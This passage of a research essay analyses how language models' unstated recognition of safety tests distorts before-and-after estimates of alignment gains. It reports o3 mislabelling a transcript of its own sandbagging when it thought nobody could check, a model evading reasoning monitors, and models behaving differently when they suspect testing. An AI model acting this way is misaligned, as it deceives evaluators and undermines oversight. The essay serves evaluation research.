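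Even after these deductions, a fall in true recognition is unlikely to explain the fall in mentions. Opus 4.6 did better on both questions, including the one that no threshold can affect, so it probably recognised at least as many of the Institute's tests as Opus 4.5 did, even though it mentioned far fewer of them.

### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A model that suspects it is being tested might give a higher probability to a word such as "evaluation" even if it writes something else. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua tracked the probabilities of a few such words through the reasoning of a model organism in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* In one example, the probability of "evaluation" jumped where the model was about to write the word and did not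 build up beforehand. In another, the probabilities of "evaluation" and "deployed" differed by around one in ten thousand. From only a handful of traces, they concluded that single words were not a useful measure.

A "logit monitor" estimates how likely a model is to write "The user might be testing" as it reasons. The monitor appends this phrase after each sentence of the reasoning trace and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the phrase's tokens. The highest value in the trace is the run's score. When these scores were used to distinguish safety benchmark prompts from real user prompts for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, a single run per prompt gave an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the model's explicit statements of evaluation awareness gave 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. The monitor reached 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning.

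The monitor's scores depend more on the prompt than on the individual run. Whether a run contained a statement explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores on the benchmark, while whether the prompt had produced a statement in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. The recognition rate a_T is a share of runs, so an evaluator can't calculate it directly from these scores. The scores also depend on the choice of phrase. Scores for "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with scores for "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with scores for "This is a fictional scenario".

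The monitor's main weakness in a before-and-after comparison is that it depends on the same writing habit as the count. If safety training weakens a model's habit of writing that the user might be testing it, the probability of the phrase and the number of statements will both fall, even if recognition stays the same. Both measurements would then wrongly suggest that recognition had fallen. A change in vocabulary, like o3's growing use of "watchers", would have the same effect. The monitor is more useful for comparing prompts within one model, where the habit stays the same.

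### Planted markers

A more direct approach is to train a model to do something visible when it recognises a test, then count how often it does so. The simplest example is a version of Nvidia's Nemotron trained on documents stating that evaluators like type hints in code and ordinary users prefer code without them. In a short project at UK AISI, a researcher gave this model coding problems and told it outright whether it was being evaluated.

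When the organism could reason first, it used type hints in about 70% of the runs described as evaluations and 12% of those described as deployment. Statements about evaluation accompanied practically all of the excess in evaluation runs, so counting these statements missed almost nothing. When a single line in the prompt told the organism to answer at once without reasoning, it used type hints in about 25% of evaluation runs and 11% of deployment runs, but made almost no statements about evaluation, so the count missed nearly all of the excess. Kroiz and colleagues found the same kind of unstated recognition in a related organism, although they discarded 17% of their no-reasoning responses because the model had reasoned anyway.

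The UK AISI experiment was small, and its prompts made recognition easy by announcing the evaluation. Small changes in wording weakened the effect considerably. The model organism may also have been unusually ready to write about evaluators and type hints because it had learned from documents about them. The results therefore do not show that ordinary models state nearly all their recognition when they are allowed to reason.

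Type hints also appear in ordinary code, so only the excess over the usual rate indicates recognition. That excess gives a rate for a group of runs but doesn't identify which runs involved recognition. The section sign that Donnelly and colleagues planted in Qwen3.5-27B can label individual runs, because the original model used it in fewer than 1% of runs on every dataset.

The team first trained the model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models print the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned the behaviour but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. The team then had another model edit this discussion out of the traces and trained the original model to prefer the edited versions, which kept the sign in answers to test prompts. In most experiments, the team used the system prompt to tell the model that it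 was an X100 model.

The resulting model had a large, measurable amount of unstated recognition. Across 3,457 judged reasoning samples from 16 datasets, the sign appeared in the answer 714 times, and the judge found mention of a test question in the reasoning in only 93 of those cases. The sign's frequency also depended on what the system prompt said about evaluation. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of runs by default and 94.3% when the prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt denied that there was an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

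However, the sign has a serious gap as a reference standard. It appeared in over 99% of runs on two multiple-choice benchmarks, where the format looks like an exam, but was rare in most safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original model had written about the same prompts. The organism printed the sign 72.4% of the time when the original model had remarked on a test question, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. But it printed the sign only 10.6% of the time when the original model had inferred that the user meant to evaluate it, compared with 23.7% on other prompts.

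The second kind of recognition matters most in tests of honesty or sabotage. In simulated corporate scenarios where the model can resort to blackmail, the original model wrote in 13.5% of runs that someone intended to evaluate it. The organism printed the sign in 0.2% of runs, and in only 0.4% when its prompt announced an evaluation. These scenarios look very different from the training data, so the organism may never have learned to apply the rule there. A missing sign in an alignment test is therefore poor evidence that the organism believed the situation was real.

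A marker used to compare a model before and after safety training may not work equally well in both versions. If developers plant it before the training, the training may weaken it or change what triggers it. If they plant it separately in the two finished models, one may learn it better than the other. Planting the marker also changes the model. The organism's responses were often two to five times shorter than the original model's, and its accuracy on the capability benchmarks fell slightly.

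### Reading the activations

Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to test three families of methods that read a model's internal activations. They built all three on the original model so that none could learn what the sign meant. They then applied the methods to the organism at 11 points, from the start of the user's message to the early part of the answer.

The first family consisted of ten linear probes. Four were directions between paired prompts about evaluation and deployment, the same approach Heidari and colleagues used for the Olmo models. The other six came from the original model's activations just before it stated that it recognised a test.

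The second family was based on the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into words that the model is inclined to write. It calculates softmax(W · norm(J · h)), where h is the activation, J is an average linear approximation of the model's remaining layers, and W converts the result into a score for each token. The researchers compared the probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "customer" and "production".

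The third family used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. The oracle was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

Donnelly and colleagues report AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how well a method ranks runs with the sign above runs without it (0.5 is chance). The table gives the best reading from each family, all taken just before the model starts to reason. WildChat contains real user conversations, and BBH contains reasoning problems. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts that hint at a test.

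| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

Even the best median is too low for estimating a recognition rate. If scores for runs with and without the sign were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 10% of the runs without the sign would catch only about 32% of the runs with it. If 15% of runs had the sign, nearly two-thirds of the flagged runs would not have it.

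The medians also overstate the probes' performance, because each is the best of many combinations of method and position. When the researchers tested 12 neutral directions in the same way, the 95th percentile of the results had a median of 0.692, higher than the best probe's. BBH is also an easy case, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The probes built from paired prompts had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

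The methods may still detect recognition despite these scores, because the sign is an imperfect label for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognition occurs in 30% of runs and that the sign appears in 60% of those runs and 5% of the others. A perfect detector of recognition would then have an AUC of only 0.84 when scored against the sign. Moderate error of this kind cannot explain the results on Triggers, which are too close to chance, but a label that tracks the wrong kind of recognition could.

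The organism's training may also have altered the activations that the methods were built to read. An evaluator who fits a probe to a model before safety training and applies it afterward faces the same problem. If the probe's score falls, recognition may have fallen or the probe may have stopped working. Fitting a new probe to each model avoids applying an outdated one, but the two scores may then be on different scales.

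Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, obtained better results with organisms that use type hints. They trained probes on pairs of test and deployment prompts unrelated to coding, then applied them to coding tasks. The probes still worked after the researchers removed statements about evaluation from the text, with an AUROC of 0.81 in a Nemotron organism and 0.71 in a smaller Qwen3.5 organism. These results do not contradict those of Donnelly and colleagues, because telling test-like contexts from deployment-like ones is probably easier than predicting which individual runs will contain a sign. They show that the activations contain information about the context, but not that the model recognised the test in a given run.

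A probe can also pick up something that accompanies recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates directions that represent the situation from directions that represent the choice of how to act. It also reports testing four contrasts from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality carried over, and it mixed awareness of evaluation with harmfulness. Safety training is meant to change how a model handles harmful requests, so the readings of a probe that partly detects harmfulness could shift after training even if the model recognised the same tests.

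### Resampling the reasoning

Resampling starts from a trace in which the model mentions a test. The researcher cuts the trace before the mention and has the model continue from there, repeating this until a continuation does not mention a test. If the model still acts as it does in tests, something other than the mention is causing the behaviour.

The project at UK AISI tried this on the type-hint organism, with up to 20 attempts for each response. The organism used type hints about 10% of the time for other reasons, so removing recognition should have brought the rate down to that level. Instead, about half of the resampled responses still contained type hints. Starting again from the beginning worked only slightly better than starting from the paragraph before the mention. Over all runs, the rate would have been around 40%, well above the 25% for the organism when it did not reason.

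The researcher's explanation is that recognition can influence the reasoning without appearing in it. An organism that has noticed an evaluation may write about "professional coding standards" and then add type hints, without mentioning the evaluation. By the project's rough estimate, this route accounted for about 15 percentage points of type hints after resampling, and recognition that bypassed the reasoning accounted for another 15. The split assumes that the second route is equally common with and without reasoning, which nobody has checked.

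Montoya and colleagues also found that test-dependent behaviour survives the removal of statements, but the amount varied greatly. After they resampled away every statement they could detect, the Nemotron organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones. In the Qwen3.5 organism, the gap was 65.3 points. An evaluator could not have predicted either gap from the statements, since both organisms had no detectable statements left.

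The remaining change in behaviour may even understate how much recognition remains. Experiments in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggest that stating awareness reinforces the change in behaviour. If so, removing the statement weakens that change even when the model still recognises the test.

Kroiz and colleagues used resampling to find where recognition begins in a model's reasoning. They restarted a trace from seven points, 50 times each, and recorded how often the model went on to mention evaluation. In one example, most continuations mentioned it even from early points, which suggests that the model was already inclined to suspect a test. In another, where the user's request was neutral, few continuations mentioned it when restarted before the sentence that mentioned it in the original trace. Two traces are too few to show which pattern is typical.

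Resampling has a selection problem when applied to ordinary models. It starts with runs in which the model states that it recognises the test, and these may differ from runs in which it recognises the test silently. If safety training makes the model state its recognition less often, fewer runs will be available for resampling after training, and they may be less typical. Ordinary models also have no planted marker, so the evaluator must decide which behaviour shows that recognition remains. Good behaviour is the natural choice in a safety test, but training is supposed to produce it whether or not the model recognises the test.

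### What developers report about missed recognition

Anthropic tried to estimate unstated recognition in Opus 4.6 directly. It used a blackmail scenario, one of its less realistic tests, and randomly sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses. An activation oracle wrote a free-form description of the activation at each token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each description mentioned awareness of being evaluated. A run counted as showing recognition if at least one description did. By this measure, the model showed very high rates of unstated recognition. When Anthropic suppressed one internal direction associated with testing, stated recognition almost disappeared, but the rate measured with the oracle remained fairly high.

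A run counts as positive if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions evaluation, so false positives are likely. If each description had an independent 2% chance of mentioning evaluation by mistake, about 64% of runs in which the model did not recognise the test would still count as positive. Applying the same measurement to ordinary conversations would show how much of the high rate comes from false positives. Anthropic trained the oracle on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, so the oracle's accuracy could differ on a later version of the model. The result supports Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 recognises tests without mentioning them, but it gives only a vague idea of how often.

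METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model obscures. It agreed with the report that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also thought that there might be further undetected behaviours like those already found.

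OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The first finding suggests that recognition has increased, which would raise the count. The second raises the possibility that the model can also keep more of that recognition out of the trace, which would lower the count, although evading a monitor in a test is not the same as omitting a remark about being tested.

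The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. In thezvi's view, this is a loss of ground, because evaluations are likely to become more misleading as models advance. Despite the similar scores, the new model could behave worse when it does not recognise a test, depending on how much more often it recognises tests than the older model and how recognition changes its behaviour.

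## When the undercount inflates a gain and when it hides one

The undercount distorts a measured gain only through how evaluators use the count, because missing a case of recognition doesn't change what the model did in that run. Evaluators may take a low rate of flagged runs to mean that recognition hardly matters, drop the flagged runs and compare the rest, or adjust for the flag statistically.

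### The headline comparison

Recognition occurs in a share a_T of a model's test runs. The model misbehaves at the aware rate in those runs and at the unaware rate in the others, so its headline rate is the weighted average (1 − a_T)·r^U_T + a_T·r^A_T. Since the recognition effect d_T is the unaware rate minus the aware rate, this simplifies to

m_T = r^U_T − a_T·d_T

Subtracting the trained model's rate from the untrained model's gives the apparent gain:

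m_0 − m_1 = (r^U_0 − r^U_1) + a_1·d_1 − a_0·d_0

The term in brackets is the unaware gain, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from recognition. The judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are not in the formula, so the apparent gain is the same whether the judge misses every case of recognition or none. For example, the fall in o3's covert actions did not depend on how the researchers counted recognition.

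The apparent gain can still be a poor estimate of the unaware gain. If the recognition effect is positive and equally large in both models, the apparent gain exceeds the unaware gain by that effect multiplied by the rise in the recognition rate. If recognition is equally common before and after training, the apparent gain is a weighted average of the gains in unaware and aware runs. A model that already behaves well when it recognises a test has little room to improve in aware runs, so the apparent gain then understates the unaware gain.

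Whether the undercount distorts the measured gain depends on d, the effect of recognition on behaviour. If d is zero, the extra terms vanish and the undercount is harmless. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed, as Heidari and colleagues note.

### What remains after dropping the flagged runs

Filtering looks like the obvious remedy: drop the runs in which the model said it was being tested, and compare the rest. Suppose first that the judge makes no false positives, and that among runs with recognition it flags misbehaving and well-behaved runs equally often. The judge then flags a share a_T·s_T of all runs. The runs that remain make up 1 − a_T·s_T of the total, and a_T(1 − s_T) of the total are runs in which the model recognised the test without the judge noticing. The hidden share is therefore

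w_T = a_T(1 − s_T) / (1 − a_T·s_T)

The misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs has the same form as the headline rate, with w in place of a:

q_T = r^U_T − w_T·d_T

The filtered gain is then

q_0 − q_1 = (r^U_0 − r^U_1) + w_1·d_1 − w_0·d_0

The hidden share is never larger than the true recognition rate, so under these assumptions filtering never moves a model's rate further from its unaware rate. But filtering may bring the two only slightly closer. In the section-sign organism built by Donnelly and colleagues, the judge caught only about one in eight of the runs with the sign. If the sign marks recognition and the judge flagged no runs without it, dropping the flagged runs would have lowered the share with recognition from about 21% to about 18%.

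A gain is the difference between two rates. If filtering corrects one rate much more than the other, the estimated gain can become less accurate even though both rates have become more accurate.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In example A, the model misbehaves in 20% of unaware runs and 5% of aware runs, both before and after training. The trained model recognises tests far more often but mentions this far less often. In example B, training lowers the rate of misbehaviour in unaware runs by 10 percentage points. It doesn't change how often the model recognises tests, but it makes the model much more likely to mention that it is being tested.

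| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True recognition (a) | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (s) | 50% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Flagged runs (v) | 10% | 6% | 6% | 48% |
| Unaware rate (r^U) | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Aware rate (r^A) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Headline rate (m) | 17% | 11% | 15% | 11% |
| Hidden share (w) | 11.1% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 23.1% |
| Filtered rate (q) | 18.3% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

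The raw gain in example A is 6 points, all of it due to recognition. Filtering increases it to about 7. With 1,000 runs per model, the filter removes 100 runs with recognition before training and misses another 100, which stay in the sample with 800 unaware runs. After training, it removes only 60 and misses 540, which stay in with 400 unaware runs. Filtering therefore brings the untrained model's rate 1.3 points closer to the true 20%, but the trained model's rate only 0.4 points closer.

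An evaluator who kept all the runs but relied on the flagged rates would also go wrong. Flagged recognition fell from 10% to 6%, which looks like evidence that recognition cannot explain the gain. Even if the evaluator knew that the recognition effect was 15 points, using the flagged rates in the formula instead of the true ones would put recognition's contribution at −0.6 points. The evaluator would then conclude that the true gain was 6.6 points, slightly larger than the raw one.

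In example B the raw gain is 4 points, less than half the true gain of 10, because the 60% of runs that were aware had a rate of 5% throughout and could not improve. Filtering turns this gain into a loss of about 1 point. Before training, the filter removes few of the well-behaved aware runs, so the untrained model still looks much better than it is. After training, the filter removes most of them, which brings the measured rate much closer to the unaware rate of 20%. An evaluator might conclude that the training did slight harm.

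A fall in the flagged rate is just as hard to interpret when evaluators change the test instead of the model. For version 2.0 of Petri, its tool for testing one model with another, Anthropic added a realism classifier and edited the scenario instructions. Together, these changes lowered measured evaluation awareness on Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested. If true recognition had halved, and recognition reduces misbehaviour, the headline rate should have risen. Perhaps recognition fell less than measured, or perhaps it has little effect on behaviour. The rise could also have been too small to notice. In a hypothetical case where recognition lowers misbehaviour by 15 percentage points, a fall in recognition from 10% to 5% would raise the misbehaviour rate by only 0.75 points.

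### Which way the error goes

When the recognition effect is positive and the same in both models, the filtered gain is too large if training increases the hidden share and too small if training reduces it. More recognition and lower sensitivity both increase the hidden share, so a model that comes to recognise more tests and mention fewer of them will always look more improved than it is, as in example A.

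The direction is uncertain when recognition and sensitivity rise together, as they may have in the anti-scheming study. A moderate rise in sensitivity is unlikely to cancel a large rise in recognition. If recognition rises from 20% to 60%, as in example A, sensitivity would have to rise from 50% to about 92% to keep the hidden share unchanged.

If recognition makes the model misbehave more, d is negative and all these directions reverse. If the aware rate in example A were 35% instead of 5%, the raw comparison would show misbehaviour rising by 6 points and the filtered comparison would show it rising by about 7, although nothing had changed in the unaware runs. A negative d is plausible. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that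 safety researchers were about to review its response, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison. Being told about a review is different from recognising a test unaided, but the post suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume d has the same sign in different models.

Training can also change the recognition effect, d. If d is positive and shrinks while the hidden share stays the same, the filtered gain is too small. This will often happen when training succeeds, because a lower unaware rate leaves less room between it and the aware rate. If d changes from positive to negative, the filtered gain is also too small, and if d changes from negative to positive, it is too large, regardless of which hidden share is larger.

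Training can change d by changing which kind of test the model thinks it is in. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 runs of Qwen3-32B on each of 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention being tested. The model refused in 34.7% of unflagged runs, 42.6% of runs where it wrote only that the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% of runs where it wrote only that the user was testing its safety. If d is an average over both kinds of recognition, training that makes the model think more often that it is in a safety test will increase d, even if the effect of each kind of recognition on behaviour stays the same.

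### Why equal sensitivity is not enough

Evaluators might hope that an error common to both models cancels out. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) describes a related habit in epidemiology. Researchers justify ignoring non-differential error in an exposure or outcome because it often, but not always, biases results towards finding no effect.

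It fails for the filtered comparison. With the same sensitivity s in both models, the difference between the hidden shares is

w_1 − w_0 = (1 − s)(a_1 − a_0) / [(1 − a_1·s)(1 − a_0·s)]

If the judge is equally sensitive before and after training, the hidden shares are equal only when it catches all recognition or when recognition is equally common in both models. In example A, a sensitivity of 50% gives hidden shares of 11.1% before training and 42.9% after, and a filtered gain of about 4.8 points when the true gain is zero. The error is non-differential, but it still produces a false gain because the model that recognises more tests also has more missed cases.

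The filtered gain of 4.8 points is still more accurate than the raw gain of 6. If sensitivity and the effect of recognition are the same for both models, filtering is guaranteed to help as long as the two recognition rates add up to no more than 100%. Above that, filtering can make the comparison less accurate even though the judge is equally sensitive for both models. In another invented example, recognition rises from 60% to 90% and everything else matches example A with 50% sensitivity. The raw gain is 4.5 points and the filtered gain is 5.8. The filter removes nearly half of the trained model's runs, but more than four-fifths of the remaining runs still contain recognition.

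Instead of filtering on the flag, the evaluator can adjust for it by comparing the two models separately on flagged and unflagged runs, then averaging the two differences with the same weights for both models. Statisticians have studied this kind of adjustment mainly for confounders, variables that affect both who receives a treatment and how they fare. According to *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024), researchers widely adjust for a confounder measured with non-differential error, and earlier proofs justify this in several realistic settings. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) gives conditions under which the adjusted estimate falls between the unadjusted one and the truth.

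Recognition comes after training and may be affected by it, so it is not a confounder here, but the arithmetic is the same. When recognition rises from 60% to 90%, the flagged runs show no gain and the unflagged runs show a gain of 5.8 points. If both models have the same number of runs, 37.5% of all runs are flagged. Weighting by these shares gives an adjusted gain of about 3.7 points, which is closer to the true zero than the raw 4.5. This improvement depends on sensitivity being the same for both models. In example A, where sensitivity falls from 50% to 10%, the same adjustment gives a gain of about 6.4 points, which is worse than the raw 6.

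### False positives and flags that depend on behaviour

When the judge also flags some runs without recognition, the hidden share becomes

w_T = a_T(1 − s_T) / (1 − v_T)

where v_T now includes the mistaken flags. These flags remove unaware runs, the ones the evaluator wants to keep, so the hidden share goes up. Filtering lowers the share of runs with recognition only if the judge flags runs with recognition more often than runs without it. In the trained model of example A, a false-positive rate of 10% would equal the sensitivity. The filter would then delete a tenth of the runs at random, and recognition would remain in 60% of the rest. With that false-positive rate in both models, the filtered gain is about 7.2 points instead of 7.

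The change is this small only if mistaken flags are unrelated to behaviour. They may be related if the judge flags reasoning about instructions as recognition, as the loose judge used by Heidari and colleagues did, because a model that reasons at length about its instructions may also behave better or worse than one that doesn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that no recognition occurs, that a model misbehaves in 20% of runs before and after training, and that the judge makes mistakes only after training. If it flags a quarter of the well-behaved runs, the filtered rate rises to 25% and the training seems to have done harm. If it flags a quarter of the misbehaving runs instead, the filtered rate falls to about 15.8%, an apparent gain of 4.2 points.

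Evaluators can reduce such mistakes by checking the flags a second time. Zhuang and Aranguri used a second grading step to remove runs that mentioned an evaluation for other reasons, such as the model believing its job was to administer one. A person who graded 40 runs without seeing the pipeline's labels agreed with its first two steps 90% of the time. That is reasonable agreement for a single model, but if the remaining mistakes are more common before training than after, or among refusals than among compliant answers, a filtered comparison could still be off by several points.

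Correct flags can depend on behaviour too. The formula for the filtered rate assumes that misbehaviour is as common in runs with unstated recognition as in runs with stated recognition. If a model mentions the test mainly when it goes on to be honest, that assumption is false, and d in the formula has to describe only the runs with unstated recognition. In example A, the filtered gain could be from 6.1 to 10.4 points, depending on which runs with recognition the judge flags in each model, so it would always exceed the raw gain of 6 points.

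### When filtering helps

Filtering works well when the judge detects nearly all recognition in both models. If its sensitivity is 90% before and after training, the false gain in example A falls from 6 points to about 1.6. The judge needs higher sensitivity as recognition becomes more common. At 90% sensitivity, the hidden share is about 2% when recognition occurs in 20% of runs and 13% when it occurs in 60%.

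A high flagged rate doesn't show that the filter has caught most of the recognition. For the system card of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tested the model on many variants of three extreme scenarios, in which it could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often said that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results rather than report only the unflagged runs, because the variants were so similar that it thought the model probably recognised the test throughout. In the notation used here, Anthropic judged w to be close to a. That was sensible, because a model that calls one scenario a test is unlikely to think a near-copy is real, even if it doesn't comment.

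Some tests filter the runs before any analyst sees them. In UK AISI's simulations, for example, the model playing the user rolls back a conversation after a mention of a test. Souly and colleagues report some results for the last branch only. They warn that this branch may still contain recognition that the evaluator model missed, although they expect the effect to be minor with current models because the evaluator does not search hard. Unlike dropping a run, retrying it may produce a more convincing scenario and so reduce true recognition. But if the task itself reveals the test, repeated attempts will eventually produce a branch with the same recognition and no mention of it.

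Psychologists have encountered the hidden share in experiments on unconscious processing, where they look for effects only in participants or trials that show no awareness of a stimulus. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes the pitfalls of selecting data this way after the experiment. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, explain that this selection misclassifies some aware participants as unaware, because low awareness scores are partly due to chance. They propose using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, to classify participants as unaware only when there is positive evidence that they lack the knowledge. A filter on stated recognition doesn't require such evidence, and passes any run in which the model wrote nothing about a test.

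The closest equivalent of the filtered comparison is in survey research, where researchers often analyse only the people who pass attention checks, such as a question about favourite colours that tells respondents to pick red and green whatever they prefer. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show that this can cause substantial bias in either direction, and that when the check comes after the treatment, the treatment may affect the check's errors. They reanalysed an experiment on whether news framing changes support for allowing a Ku Klux Klan rally. Its four attention checks had pass rates of 69% to 81% but correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.47. After allowing for errors in the checks, the estimated effect among attentive people was larger than the effect in the whole sample or among those who passed.

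Even if every case of awareness were counted, comparing only the unaware cases before and after training could mislead. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that dropping cases because of something the treatment may have affected distorts estimates even in a randomised experiment, because the cases left in the two groups may no longer be alike. With a language model, the prompts left before and after training may differ. Suppose that half the prompts in a test are crude traps, on which the model misbehaves 10% of the time when unaware, and half are subtle ones, on which it misbehaves 30% of the time when unaware. Before training it recognises no tests, so its rate of misbehaviour when unaware is 20%. After training it recognises all of the crude traps and none of the subtle ones, so only the subtle prompts are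 left and the rate is 30%. Training appears to have made the model worse by 10 percentage points, although its unaware behaviour has not changed on any prompt.

The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that prompts matter this much in practice. Zhuang and Aranguri compared refusals in unflagged runs with refusals in runs where the model thought its safety was being tested. The gap was about 45 points when they pooled all the runs, but about 35 when they weighted every prompt equally. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by comparing the two models prompt by prompt and giving each prompt the same weight in both. The crude traps still can't be compared, because the trained model has no unaware runs on them.

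## How recognising a test changes behaviour

The direction of the error depends on whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse, and researchers have found both. Some compare runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not. Others intervene, for example by deleting a sentence from the model's reasoning or adding a line to the prompt, and then measure behaviour again. The two approaches can give different answers even for the same model.

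### Comparing runs and intervening

The recognition effect d_T is the difference between two rates, so it can be large even if recognition has no influence on what a model does. In the previous section's invented example, the trained model recognises all the crude traps and none of the subtle ones. If recognition had no influence on its behaviour, d_T would still be 20 percentage points, because that is the difference in rates between the two kinds of trap. Making the crude traps look more realistic would not change the model's behaviour. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave if it stopped recognising tests needs the causal effect of recognition, which is zero in this case.

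Comparing runs of the same prompt removes the difference between prompts, but the runs can still differ in other ways. If a model grows wary of a request partway through its reasoning, it may become more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. It would then refuse more often in the runs that mention a test, even if the suspicion itself had no effect.

The undercount also distorts this kind of estimate, because the unflagged runs include some with recognition. Let p_T be the share of flagged runs in which the model really did recognise the test. If misbehaviour depends on recognition and not on whether the model states it, the misbehaviour rate in unflagged runs exceeds the rate in flagged runs by

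(p_T − w_T)·d_T

An evaluator who uses this gap to estimate d will usually underestimate it. In example A of the previous section, d is 15 points before and after training, and there are no false positives, so p is 1. The observed gap, however, falls from 13.3 points to 6.4. The evaluator might conclude that training had halved the effect of recognition, when it had only raised the hidden share.

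Interventions avoid these problems, but their results depend on how much they change the recognition rate. If a line in the prompt raises that rate from a to a′ and does nothing else, the misbehaviour rate falls by (a′ − a)·d. A small fall could mean that d is small, or that the model already recognised the test in most runs.

### Edits to the reasoning

In the anti-scheming study, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning about being evaluated and measured how often it then acted covertly. OpenAI reports that covert action became more common when the researchers removed this reasoning and less common when they inserted it. Apollo Research concludes that this reasoning causes o3 to take fewer covert actions. The edits left the prompt unchanged, so differences between prompts can't explain the result.

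One of the scenarios suggests how this works, because what o3 did depended on whether it thought someone was watching. The researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming in another evaluation, and told it that it would not be deployed if this was discovered. The model sometimes answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment. In rare cases it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and it deliberately mislabelled the transcript.

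The experiments give good evidence that d was positive for o3 in these tests, but they are less useful for estimating its size. Deletion can understate d because test-dependent behaviour can remain afterwards, as it did in the type-hint organisms. Insertion may overstate d because the model reads a firm conclusion about the test, apparently in its own words, shortly before it acts. A vague suspicion might have affected its behaviour much less.

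Insertion also reveals little about a model that has already been trained successfully. o3's final misbehaviour rate is 0.4%, so insertion can lower it by at most 0.4 points, however strongly the trained model responds to recognising a test. Deletion is more informative for such a model because it can show whether misbehaviour returns.

Similar edits have had much less effect in other models. According to a draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed sentences about evaluation partway through the traces of open-weight reasoning models and found only a limited change in behaviour. This may be compatible with the o3 result, since the models were different and awareness of being watched may affect a model more when it is deciding whether to deceive its developers than when it is answering an ordinary benchmark question. But evaluators can't treat the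 o3 result as a general rule.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic intervened on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of its text. It looked for features that had become much more prominent during the model's alignment training. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable kind of content. Several of the features related to fakery or testing, such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic then steered the model against some of these features, which means pushing its activations away from them while it runs.

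*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo Research scientist, describes the graph from the system card. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 often stated that it was being tested and seldom misbehaved. Steering against the feature for fake or suspicious content greatly reduced these statements and increased misaligned behaviour. Both changes moved the model towards its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Hobbhahn thinks this is what one would expect from removing something that the model's good behaviour partly depends on.

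Steering has an advantage over deleting sentences because it may weaken recognition that the model never states. But a feature for suspicious content may also help the model notice suspicious requests from real users. If so, removing it would make the model behave worse in real use too. Some of the rise in misbehaviour would then come from lost caution, and the experiment would overstate how much the model's good behaviour depends on believing it is in a test.

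The choice of scenarios also limits the result. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* quotes Anthropic as saying that the artificial traps it used to test Sonnet 4.5 were "very similar to ones we used in training". On these traps, stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. A model trained on near-copies of a test could learn to recognise such tests while also learning to behave well in them. The link between recognition and good behaviour might be weaker in unfamiliar scenarios.

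### Refusals in Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

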